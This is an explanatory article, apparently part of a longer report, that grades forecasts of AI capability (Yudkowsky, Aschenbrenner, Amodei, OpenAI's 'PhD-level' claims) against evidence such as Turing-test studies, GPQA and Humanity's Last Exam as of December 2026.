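An older dispute also concerns the distances between levels of intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky described a line he drew in his lectures, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right. He argued that people see a huge gap between the idiot and Einstein because they only deal with other people. The gap is tiny in the space of possible brain designs, he said, since both men have the same organs in their heads and differ at most by small genetic adjustments. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky also reported that some academics seemed to picture an evenly spaced scale, with an average human and a college professor as separate steps.

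*Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the argument that a steadily improving machine might pass through all the human levels very quickly because they are close together. The paper comes from AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on the pace of AI development. It accepts that human brains are very similar in design, but denies that this makes the range of human performance narrow or means that machines will cross it quickly. Yudkowsky's claim was about designs, and similar designs can perform very differently. For example, two engines built to the same plan may differ greatly in power if one has a faulty part.

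AI Impacts also measured how long machines took to cross the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which rise and fall with a player's results. A beginner rates around 800, and the best human on record reached 2882. Chess programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, then took about 49 years to surpass every human. The table adds AI Impacts' results for Go, English draughts (checkers), the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images.

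| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 years (about 1956 to 1994) |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years (to 2017) |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

In the three board games, programs spent decades being better than some people and worse than others. This counts against the inference that programs will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. Programs crossed that range faster in image classification, where they took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

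The data cover only a few tasks, and AI Impacts chose ones with records that allow a measurement. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, set out to answer AI Impacts' question for more tasks. It shifted its focus partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody can say when those programs passed the average person. The crossing times reflect the money and computing power people put into each problem as well as the distance itself.

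That last limit matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast. He estimated that computer chips ordinarily improve by 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. At that rate, computing power grew by about 5 to 7 OOMs over the 49 years in chess, not counting better chess programs. His best guess was that effective compute would grow by 5 OOMs from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. At that pace, language models could cover in less than a decade a distance that took chess programs half a century. The comparison is crude because the programs are very different, but it shows that the long crossing times in games do not refute a forecast of a short one now.

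Mathematics is a recent example of AI crossing the human range quickly. OpenAI's models went from failing a tenth-grade contest to producing publishable research in a little over three years. Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that it took less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That may be slow for someone who expected days or weeks, but it is far faster than in chess.

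One commentator on the dispute argued that neither side could win it as stated. One can say that Einstein is only slightly more intelligent than the idiot but that success in science depends very steeply on intelligence, or that he is vastly more intelligent and success rises in proportion. Both accounts describe the same people and achievements, and differ only in the numbers they assign to intelligence. Crossing times, unlike these numbers, can be observed, but they range from three to 49 years depending on the task and the period, so a forecaster cannot take one of them as the distance between a high schooler and a researcher.

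### The claims in December 2026

An independent audit in June 2025 compared the essay's inputs with public data and found the predicted pace "roughly supported". Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had used about twice as much computation as Aschenbrenner's trend line implied for its date, and recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a third to a half as much. Most of these computation figures are rough estimates because the developers do not publish them. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest about $320 billion in 2025, while Aschenbrenner had projected about $300 billion in AI investment worldwide. The largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 top-end chips, compared with the roughly 300,000 he had projected.

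The audit's support for the algorithmic trend is weaker than it looks. It estimated that published improvements since GPT-4 had made training 3.5 to 10 times as efficient, and spread this gain over 15 months to get 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. But 27 months had passed since GPT-4's release, which lowers the rate to between 0.24 and 0.44 OOMs a year, below the half OOM that Aschenbrenner predicted. One reader also objected that the claimed savings from new training methods often fail to appear in large training runs, so some of the improvements may have been overstated. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out whatever the leading developers discovered and kept secret, so the true rate could easily be higher. For unhobbling, the audit estimated 0.2 to 0.9 OOMs a year, using a method that its author called heuristic and unrigorous.

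Two scorecards followed in 2026, and AI models wrote part of both. For the March scorecard, Claude did the substantive analysis, Google's Gemini criticized it in two rounds, and a human supplied the prompts and framing. For the mid-2026 one, Claude helped substantially with research and drafting, while the human author reviewed the verdicts and took responsibility for them. Because language models helped judge whether language models had become as capable as predicted, the scorecards are much more useful where they cite figures a reader can check than where they give an overall mark. The mid-2026 scorecard also took its verdict on scaling from the 2025 audit, so it does not independently confirm that audit.

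Both scorecards marked down the essay's forecast for AI revenue. Aschenbrenner had sketched an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest count in March was about $60 billion. The mid-2026 scorecard also marked as wrong his expectation that freely available models would fade, since by its estimate they were only three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones. Readers disputed that verdict, some because they thought the gap was larger.

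The grades below take account of this evidence and of the results in mathematics and exams.

| Claim | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Through 2027 | Roughly on course up to mid-2025, with much doubt about algorithms |
| Models outpace college graduates | 2025/26 | Met on most set questions; not shown for a graduate's whole job |
| Models resemble a remote coworker | 2027 | Open |
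| Models do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | 2027 | Open |
| Superintelligence | End of the decade | Too early to grade |

On set questions, the claim about college graduates has come true by a wide margin. Models now score higher on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam than the best students it admits, and very few mathematics graduates could solve the research problems that models solved in 2026. The mid-2026 scorecard graded the claim "on track", citing scores of around 80 percent on benchmarks of professional tasks and programming. But there is no agreed test for "outpace". GPT-5.2 did badly on the history essays in the Tokyo exam, and none of these tests requires learning a job over months, as employers expect graduates to do. The claim is therefore still unproven if it is read strictly enough to include such work.

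Aschenbrenner's forecast about longer reasoning deserves more credit than it usually gets. He suggested that a small amount of further training might teach models to plan, check their own work and correct errors. Within four months OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning model that passed the algorithms course at ETH Zurich. He based this forecast about a specific method on what the models could not yet do, not on a school level.

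Whether Aschenbrenner's claim about AI researchers comes true depends partly on what "by 2027" means. If it means before 2027 begins, the claim has very probably failed, since by mid-2026 nobody had demonstrated a model that could do AI research on its own from start to finish. But Aschenbrenner also wrote of "the end of 2027", which leaves another year. He described the job in enough detail to check each part: reading the literature, coming up with new questions, running experiments, interpreting the results and starting again. A model that does only some of these well would not meet his definition, whatever level of education it seems to have.

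## Anthropic's forecasts of an educated human and a Nobel laureate

In August 2023, ten months before Aschenbrenner's essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast a lower level of ability than Aschenbrenner did, at an earlier date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked him when he expected something "kind of human level" (Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*). Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He thought that within two or three years, between August 2025 and August 2026, a model could seem "basically like a generally well educated human", even over an hour or so of conversation. In 2025, he and Anthropic forecast a much higher level, that of Nobel Prize winners, for 2026 or 2027.

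### The thresholds of 2023

Amodei said such a model might not be dangerous enough to threaten human existence, might not be able to take over most AI research, and might not seriously change how the economy works. He expected models to cross these three thresholds at various later times, though he suspected that all the important thresholds would come within a few years.

Patel asked why a machine that could pass for an educated person would not replace people at work. Amodei gave two reasons. AI research needs something that can speed up the thousand best experts, and a system slightly better than the average person at everything would not do that. Companies also need time to fit a chatbot into their work. He said many of Anthropic's customers were using the models far less efficiently than they could.

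He was less confident than people's retellings of the forecast suggest. He said only that this "could happen", and later said the odds for all his two-or-three-year statements might be 50-50. The main obstacle he foresaw was a deliberate slowdown for safety. Sounding educated for an hour is also a specific ability, and he thought, as OpenAI had written of GPT-4, that such abilities are much harder to predict than a model's average error.

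He also said that intelligence "isn't a spectrum", and that Claude felt to him like an intern in most areas and a savant in a few.

### How long the conversation tests lasted

Amodei specified a conversation length and a human standard, but not who would judge the model or what would count as passing. Judges could test the forecast by talking openly with a model for an hour and rating its knowledge and reasoning against those of graduates. Another option is a blind test of the kind Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Knowing too much would count against a model only in the blind test, where it might reveal that the model is the machine.

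Nearly all the evidence comes from blind tests. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the best-known ones in March 2025, 19 months after the forecast. Judges had five minutes to question a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added 15-minute games to address the objection that five minutes is too short. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. A judge who guessed would pick the machine half the time.

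| Machine | Five-minute games | Judge picked the machine | 15-minute games | Judge picked the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 73% | – | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 150 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 247 | 56% | 151 | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 36% | – | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 21% | – | – |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 95 | 17% |

ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and Jones and Bergen included it to check that judges were paying attention. The "persona" was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

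The persona is very different from Amodei's educated human. Judges also rarely tested how educated a witness was. They made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when a witness did not know something that an AI would know.

Whether a model "passes" also depends on the pass mark, which Turing did not set. Jones and Bergen required that judges do no better than chance. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) mentions a looser convention, under which a machine passes if no more than about two-thirds of judges identify it. GPT-4.5 would pass by that convention even without the persona, since 64 percent of judges identified it.

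The longer games lasted 15 minutes, a quarter of Amodei's hour, and each judge split that time between two conversations with a median of 22 messages each. There is weak evidence that more time helps judges. Llama's overall figure is the same at both lengths, but the five-minute figure includes students, who were harder to fool. Among paid online participants, who played both versions, judges picked Llama as the human in 65 percent of the short games and 56 percent of the long ones. ELIZA's figure fell from 27 to 17 percent. Either drop could be due to chance, and judges who exchanged more messages in the 15-minute games were no more accurate. But another drop of the same size would put Llama below 50 percent, so we can't assume that a pass at 15 minutes implies a pass at 60. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more to future work.

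A Finnish experiment in May 2026 came closer to an hour by the clock. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, lasting from 30 to 100 minutes. They expected judges to spot the model, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and its spoken form differs markedly from the written one. They scored the final verdicts with an identification ratio:

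(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided) = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

A ratio of 1 would mean every judge was right, and 0 would mean they did no better than chance. The judges' favorite clue was colloquial Finnish. They took it as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only two.

The games contained much less talk than their length suggests. The median judge asked five questions, and every judge was also answering someone else's questions on the same screen. The sample was also small. Of the 33 judges who were more than minimally confident, 17 were right, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds. The model was also instructed, in a prompt ChatGPT had written, to seem like a credible ordinary person rather than an intelligent one.

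Both experiments also restricted the length of the models' messages. Jones and Bergen capped messages at 300 characters, and Segersven and Henttonen told the model to match the length of the human's answer. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* objects that making human and machine messages alike in this way hides weaknesses that free conversation would expose. The objection is fair, but a cap can also hide human strengths.

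If "talk" means speech, the models were much further from passing. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested 11 spoken-dialogue systems in English and Chinese. Listeners judged each system to be human at most 38 percent of the time in either language, while they judged real speakers to be human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese. The systems included GPT-4o and others that were no longer the newest by 2026.

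Amodei's forecast was probably right about text. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could carry on a short conversation, and 2026 models knew far more than an educated person about almost any subject a judge might raise. But no one had tested this with an hour of continuous conversation, educated people for comparison, and enough games to settle the question.

### Why the economic effects were smaller

Patel interviewed Amodei again in early 2026 and told him he had been right (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Patel remembered the forecast as saying that after an hour it would be "hard to tell them apart" from a well-educated human. His version is stricter than the original, because a model can be like an educated person and still be easy to recognize as a model. GPT-4.5 without its persona may be an example.

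Patel was still unsatisfied. He had assumed that a system able to do this could also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not. He moved on to a specific job before Amodei could reply, but parts of Amodei's answer appear throughout the rest of the interview.

The first part is what Amodei calls diffusion, the time it takes organizations to adopt a technology. A large company has to get a coding tool past its lawyers and security staff, justify the cost and roll it out to thousands of developers. He thought AI was spreading faster than any earlier technology, and pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, to $9–10 billion in 2025. But he also said that models still lacked some abilities, and he saw their limited reliability at operating a computer as one of the things holding back their use.

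Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse for what the models cannot do. He argued that employers hire people all the time, even though it is slow and risky, and that an AI that can read a company's files in minutes should be easier to bring in. He had tried for years to build tools for simple text tasks, such as finding the best clips in a transcript. The models did a seven-out-of-ten job, and he couldn't help them improve as he would a new employee, so he still hired people.

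Amodei replied that programmers seldom complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at their company. It reads the existing code and picks up much of what a new programmer would take months to learn. He compared this to a weaker, shorter-lived form of on-the-job learning. A model could take in a million tokens at once, which he equated with days or weeks of human reading. He thought this, plus the models' very broad knowledge, might be enough, and he saw a good chance that developers would solve longer-term learning within a year or two.

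Patel's argument is stronger when it comes to his own work. He has been trying to use AI for years and doesn't face a large company's delays, so slow diffusion can't explain why he still needs human editors. Models do well in Amodei's example because a codebase records much of what a newcomer needs to know. Patel's taste in clips isn't written down, and an editor learns it over months. An hour's conversation would not reveal this difference between models and people, because neither has to learn a job in that time. The forecast could therefore come true without the economic effects Patel expected. Amodei had warned of this in 2023, though he blamed insufficient skill and friction rather than an inability to learn on the job.

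Amodei also said in 2026 that models had progressed from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work. He said this was roughly as he had expected, "plus or minus a year or two", which is a wide margin for a forecast of two or three years.

### A country of geniuses

In February 2025, after an AI summit in Paris, Amodei said in a statement that AI would be like a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Anthropic), a phrase from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

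In a submission on AI policy to the US government on March 6, Anthropic (2025) defined "powerful AI" and said it could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic was firmer in the summary on its website, where it said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. If no such system exists by the middle of 2027, the website's forecast will have failed, but the submission's forecast could hardly be judged too early because it gave only an earliest date.

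The submission lists four properties. The table sets each beside the evidence in December 2026.

| Property | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines" | Research results in mathematics, such as an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Some evidence in mathematics; not shown for most disciplines |
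| Use of all the interfaces open to a person doing digital work | 65–70% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, in early 2026, by Amodei's account | Partly met |
| Autonomous work on complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks", asking for clarification as a capable employee would | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, by the company's own rating and under human supervision | Partly met |
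| Control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | The submission sets no standard of skill | Cannot be graded as written |

The first property is the hardest to establish. Nobel laureates have not sat a common test, so there is no human baseline. Each laureate wins for a particular discovery, usually in one field, and none matches other laureates "across most disciplines". The best evidence so far comes from mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize and where a computer can check a proof. Amodei said in the 2026 interview that he was less sure about work that is hard to verify, such as a discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method that won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. His doubt therefore covers much of the work that wins Nobel Prizes.

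On the second property, Amodei recalled that OSWorld scores had been around 15 percent a year and a quarter earlier, so progress was fast. But an employee's work involves many such tasks in sequence. If a model completes 70 percent of tasks and its failures are independent, it completes five in a row only about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵).

Anthropic has not claimed that the forecast has come true. When asked about the country of geniuses in early 2026, Amodei told Patel, "We don't have that now." His hunch was that it had a 50-50 chance of arriving in one to two years, or maybe one to three, and he put the chance within ten years at 90 percent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported a similar belief in January, that it would arrive "within a year or two". Amodei wrote in an essay online by June 2026 that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the steady gains from more computing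 power, held for "only a year or two longer".

A year or two from June 2026 is mid-2027 to mid-2028. The website's window in March 2025 centered around the start of 2027, so the expected date slipped by about a year in 15 months. Amodei had said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two, and his February 2025 statement allowed for a date as late as 2030. The deadline in the firm version of the forecast is still a few months away, but judging by Amodei's later dates, that version will probably fail.

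### An impression and a set of abilities

Amodei's first forecast was about how a model comes across in conversation, and his second was about what it can do. Success at the first is weak evidence for the second. In the 15-minute games, judges picked GPT-5 only four percentage points more often than Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that was much worse at mathematics and programming. Once a model can pass as an ordinary person, getting better at science does not help it pass, and may make it easier to catch. Conversation tests of this kind are already nearly saturated as a measure of progress, even though no one has run the hour-long version.

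The second forecast is more useful to an employer or a government because it describes work that someone could assign and check. An evaluator could test for "hours, days, or even weeks" of autonomous work after choosing the tasks and an acceptable failure rate. The label "Nobel Prize winner" adds little, because judges would have to decide which part of a laureate's ability counts.

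## The claim of PhD-level ability

AI models are easier to compare with PhD holders than with Nobel laureates, because thousands of people earn a PhD every year and researchers can pay some of them to answer the same questions as a model. OpenAI did this in 2024, and the result became the main evidence for calling AI "PhD-level". Within a year, people were using the phrase to describe much more than the test had measured.

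### From "specific tasks" to "anything"

In June 2024, Mira Murati forecast PhD-level intelligence only for "specific tasks", within a "year and a half", or by December 2025. She didn't name the tasks, so it is unclear exactly what would have proved her wrong. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had recently made a prediction that is easier to check. According to The Decoder, he thought the next generation of models would probably pass PhD qualifying exams.

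OpenAI announced o1 three months after Murati's talk. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) claimed that o1 exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a benchmark of biology, physics and chemistry questions. OpenAI had recruited people with PhDs to answer the questions for comparison. It added that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. It also reported that human raters did not prefer o1-preview to the older GPT-4o on some language tasks.

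Sam Altman dropped these limits when he launched GPT-5 in August 2025. PBS quotes him as saying that using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand". In 14 months, OpenAI's leaders had gone from claiming PhD-level ability on unspecified tasks, to claiming it on some problems in three sciences, to claiming it in every subject. Altman's only remaining hedge was to describe what a conversation felt like. Most users can't check that impression, because people who need an expert in a subject usually can't tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible.

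Murati's own version came true about 15 months early if GPQA counts as one of her tasks. She deserves only limited credit for foresight, because she was in charge of technology at the company about to release o1 and may well have seen early results.

### How GPQA works

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in November 2023. They wanted questions that an intelligent outsider could not answer even with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry.

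An expert wrote each question, and another expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question once before a third expert tried it. Three skilled people from outside the field also attempted it, with unrestricted access to the web and large bonuses for correct answers. They spent more than half an hour on the average question and got 34 percent right.

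The outsiders scored 34 percent, and guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so they learned very little from their searches. If they guessed at random when they did not know the answer, the share k of questions they could answer satisfies k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.34, so k is 12 percent. By the same formula, experts who scored 65 percent could answer about 53 percent of the questions.

GPQA cost about $120,000 to create. Rein's team paid experts almost $100 an hour on average, and budgeted roughly 30 minutes for writing a question and 15 minutes for an expert to answer it. GPQA therefore tests hard thinking over short periods, while most of a doctoral student's work takes far longer.

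Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. For a question to be included, both experts who checked it had to choose the writer's answer, or one had to choose it and the other had to have made a clear mistake. Most of the people from outside the field who tried the question also had to get it wrong.

### Three scores for human experts

People quote at least three figures for how well experts do on GPQA. The lowest, 65 percent, is what the experts who checked the questions scored on the full set Rein's team collected, before filtering. The other 35 percent included both faulty questions and sound questions that an expert got wrong. In a quarter of these disagreements, the expert afterwards described a mistake of their own. Adding these cases gives 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74 percent. This figure estimates how many of the questions have an answer that experts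 can agree on, though people also quote it as a human score.

The highest figure, about 80 percent, covers the same group of experts but only the Diamond questions. It is too high to be a fair baseline because Rein's team chose those questions partly for the experts' success on them. At least one of the two experts who tried each question had answered it correctly, so the experts' average could not have fallen below 50 percent even if they had all guessed.

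The experts OpenAI recruited scored 69.7 percent on Diamond. Their score is the best of the three baselines for judging a model tested on Diamond, because they played no part in selecting the questions. The way the questions were selected probably explains much of the ten-point gap between them and the original experts. Different people and incentives may explain the rest, but OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many experts it recruited, how long they had or what it paid them.

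| Expert score | Who answered | Questions | When a model passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Experts who checked the questions | All questions collected | September 2024: o1-preview, 73.3% |
| 69.7% | PhDs recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | September 2024: o1-preview, 73.3% |
| About 80% | Experts who checked the questions | Diamond | December 2024: o3, about 88% |

The model scores are for Diamond, so the first row compares scores on two different sets of questions. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when the benchmark came out, and GPT-4o scored 50.6 percent in OpenAI's tests. Then o1-preview passed both of the lower baselines. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until the following April. The models were improving so fast that the choice of human baseline changes the date they passed it by only about three months.

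The first model to outscore OpenAI's experts, o1-preview, did so by only 3.6 points, or seven questions out of 198. The full o1 model scored 77.3 percent, a lead of 15 questions. Its advantage came largely from physics, where it scored 92.8 percent, compared with 69.2 in biology and 64.7 in chemistry. The label "PhD-level" would have given a chemist in 2024 too high an opinion of o1's ability in chemistry.

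A physicist would have underestimated o1's breadth. The human baseline combines specialists who each answered questions in their own science, and skilled people answering outside their own science scored only 34 percent. Very few people could match o1 across all three sciences. It could therefore be far broader than almost anyone with a PhD while being no better than an ordinary specialist in one of the subjects.

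Scores also vary with the tester's settings. Anthropic reported 65 percent on Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55 percent over 16 runs. That 10-point gap is twice the gap between the two lower human baselines. Epoch AI also found that some models scored around 15 percent, worse than random guessing, because they did not write their answers in the required format.

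By September 2026, the GPQA Diamond benchmark could measure almost no further progress. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20 and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70. The gap between first and third place is a question and a half. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

Some of the remaining errors may come from flawed questions. One physics question concerns Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum system. The writer misused the term and made a mistake in a formula, but a physicist could still tell which option was intended. A model can be marked right on such a question by guessing what the writer meant. Rein's team thought that between 74 and 100 percent of Diamond questions were sound, probably near the top of that range. A score of 95 percent fits that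 estimate, but it would also fit if more questions were flawed and models could predict the intended answers, or if the questions, which have been public since 2023, were in the models' training data.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. They wanted questions that models failed, whereas GPQA's makers had selected questions on which experts agreed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how they chose HLE's questions.

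The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Contributors first tested each question on several leading models. The organizers rejected a question if any model answered it correctly, but kept a multiple-choice question if the models did worse on average than random guessing. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which produced a question that passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped to improve these questions, and organizers and experts chose the final set, which has 2,500 public questions and a private set to detect contamination.

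Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the exam. Other questions require very specific knowledge, such as how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, or how to translate an inscription on a Roman tombstone. Every question has a short answer that a program can check.

| Model | HLE score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% |
| o1 | 8.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% |
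| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% |

o1, which had beaten PhDs on GPQA, got 92 percent of HLE wrong. Much of the contrast comes from how the two groups chose their questions. Any model would score low on questions that it and similar models had just failed. The organizers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and warn against reading small changes near zero as progress. The low starting point also makes later gains look larger. A rise from 3 to 25 percent is an eightfold increase, but some of it may reflect a new model's different weaknesses, since nobody had filtered the questions against that model.

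GPT-5 answered a quarter of HLE correctly in the organizers' tests. This fits poorly with "PhD-level expert in anything", but it does not fairly refute the claim, because a linguistics professor would score close to zero on the questions about hummingbirds and higher mathematics. Google reported 37.5 percent for the later Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so GPT-5's score is well out of date as a measure of AI performance on the exam.

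Commentators often compare the models' scores with an expert score of "about 90 percent". The main results in the organizers' paper include no human score, and the 90 percent figure does not seem to come from experts who sat the exam. It could be a guess at how specialists would do on questions in their own narrow fields. Even then, it would not be a human baseline like GPQA's, which comes from known people answering known questions.

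The official answers are another reason to doubt it. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, published an audit of 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions without images. Its AI agent searched the research literature, and independent experts also examined the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published papers directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about half, while the remaining 20 percent depended on interpretation. If this is right, an expert who answered every question correctly would lose roughly 30 percent of the marks, and experts could score 90 percent in these subjects only if they shared the question writers' mistakes.

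The selection rule probably made the errors more common. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes. Suppose that 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer. Nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass the test against the models, and they would make up about 27 percent of the 13,000 questions that passed. This is only an illustration, because contributors could submit a question more than once and reviewers could remove mistakes later. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

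The audit covers about an eighth of the exam, and the error rate FutureHouse found may not apply to mathematics, where answers are easier to verify. FutureHouse also relied partly on an AI agent, which can misread a paper. It has released a smaller set of vetted questions. A score close to 100 percent on the unvetted chemistry questions would be suspect, because a model could reach it only by repeating the question writers' errors.

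"Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently. The same limit applies to GPQA, and the best-known objections to the PhD label are about abilities that neither benchmark tests.

### Consistency

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, rejected the label at the *All-In* podcast's 2025 summit, saying "I think that's nonsense" (Tangermann, *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*). Hassabis competes with OpenAI, but his reasons apply equally to his own company's models.

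He has said in interviews that the best systems can solve competition problems that only the world's top students can solve, yet they make trivial mistakes in logic if a question is phrased in a certain way. They also could not play a decent game of chess. He thinks they may be at PhD level in some areas and below high-school level in others, and he expects a general intelligence to be consistent across all areas.

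People with PhDs have uneven abilities too, and many are terrible at chess. But a chemist who knows no law will still notice if a plan for next week requires her to be in two places at once. An employer cannot assume the same of a model that fails at unexpected tasks, however well it scores on GPQA.

Newer models have weakened this objection, at least for text. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes a grade-school word problem that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong, though people get it wrong too. Some models also advised walking to a nearby carwash to get a car cleaned. But such examples were becoming harder to find. On SimpleBench, which tries to measure this kind of failure systematically, the best models had come close to the average human score in a year and a half. The author suspects that the mistakes matter little in practice, because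 a model working on a larger task would probably notice them later.

Models did worse on a task involving pictures. Epoch AI staff laid out and labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best model scored around 40 percent, while the same generation of models was scoring about 95 percent on graduate-level science. Informal trials suggested that people could do the furniture task in well under half an hour. The test was home-made and had no proper human baseline, but the difference between the two scores is the sort of gap Hassabis described.

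### Work at the edge of knowledge

The biologist Claus Wilke objects that the label is based on a misunderstanding of what a PhD involves. In a passage that FlowingData quotes, he argues that a doctorate requires tenacity rather than exceptional intelligence. He accepts that models can be tenacious as long as somebody pays for the computation, but he thinks they can't reason properly, examine their own thinking, or build an accurate picture of a research topic and keep correcting it. Above all, he says, a researcher has to deal with facts that few people have encountered or written about.

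Wilke's last point is a good reason to distrust exam scores as evidence about research. Every question on GPQA and HLE has an answer that its author already knew. A model may do well by combining things that many people have written, and its score would not show how it performs without such material. The HLE results give some support to his point about self-examination. The organizers asked each model how confident it was in each answer. A well-calibrated model is right 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence. GPT-4o's confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 89 percentage points, which means it was nearly certain of its answers even though almost all of them were wrong. GPT-5's gap was 50 points, a large improvement but still very poor for an expert whose advice someone might act on.

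The mathematical discoveries of 2026, such as the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, have since made it hard to argue that models cannot work at the edge of knowledge at all. They count less against the rest of Wilke's argument. Biologists have no equivalent of a proof checker and may need months of experiments to find out that an idea was wrong. Solving one problem also does not require a model to keep revising its understanding of a subject over several years, as a doctoral student must.

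Commenting on Wilke, FlowingData jokes that most people don't want a PhD-level assistant. It says they want quick answers from a diligent intern, whereas someone with a PhD would reply with more questions and return in five to seven years with an uncertain result. The joke is a fair criticism of the advertising, because Altman was offering expert answers "on demand", which is a strange way to describe research, though a reasonable way to describe a reference service.

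### Fortnow's oral exam

In Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed defining the term as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many PhD programs test this ability in an oral exam on a list of papers that candidates have read beforehand.

Fortnow tested GPT-5 on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes through a network. One paper proves that the algorithm is optimal and the other proves that it is not, but the results are compatible because they concern slightly different tasks. A candidate who has only skimmed the papers could easily get confused. Fortnow found the answers a little more technical than he would have liked, but he thought GPT-5 would probably have passed. He added that a good student might work harder to find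 an intuitive explanation and later extend the result.

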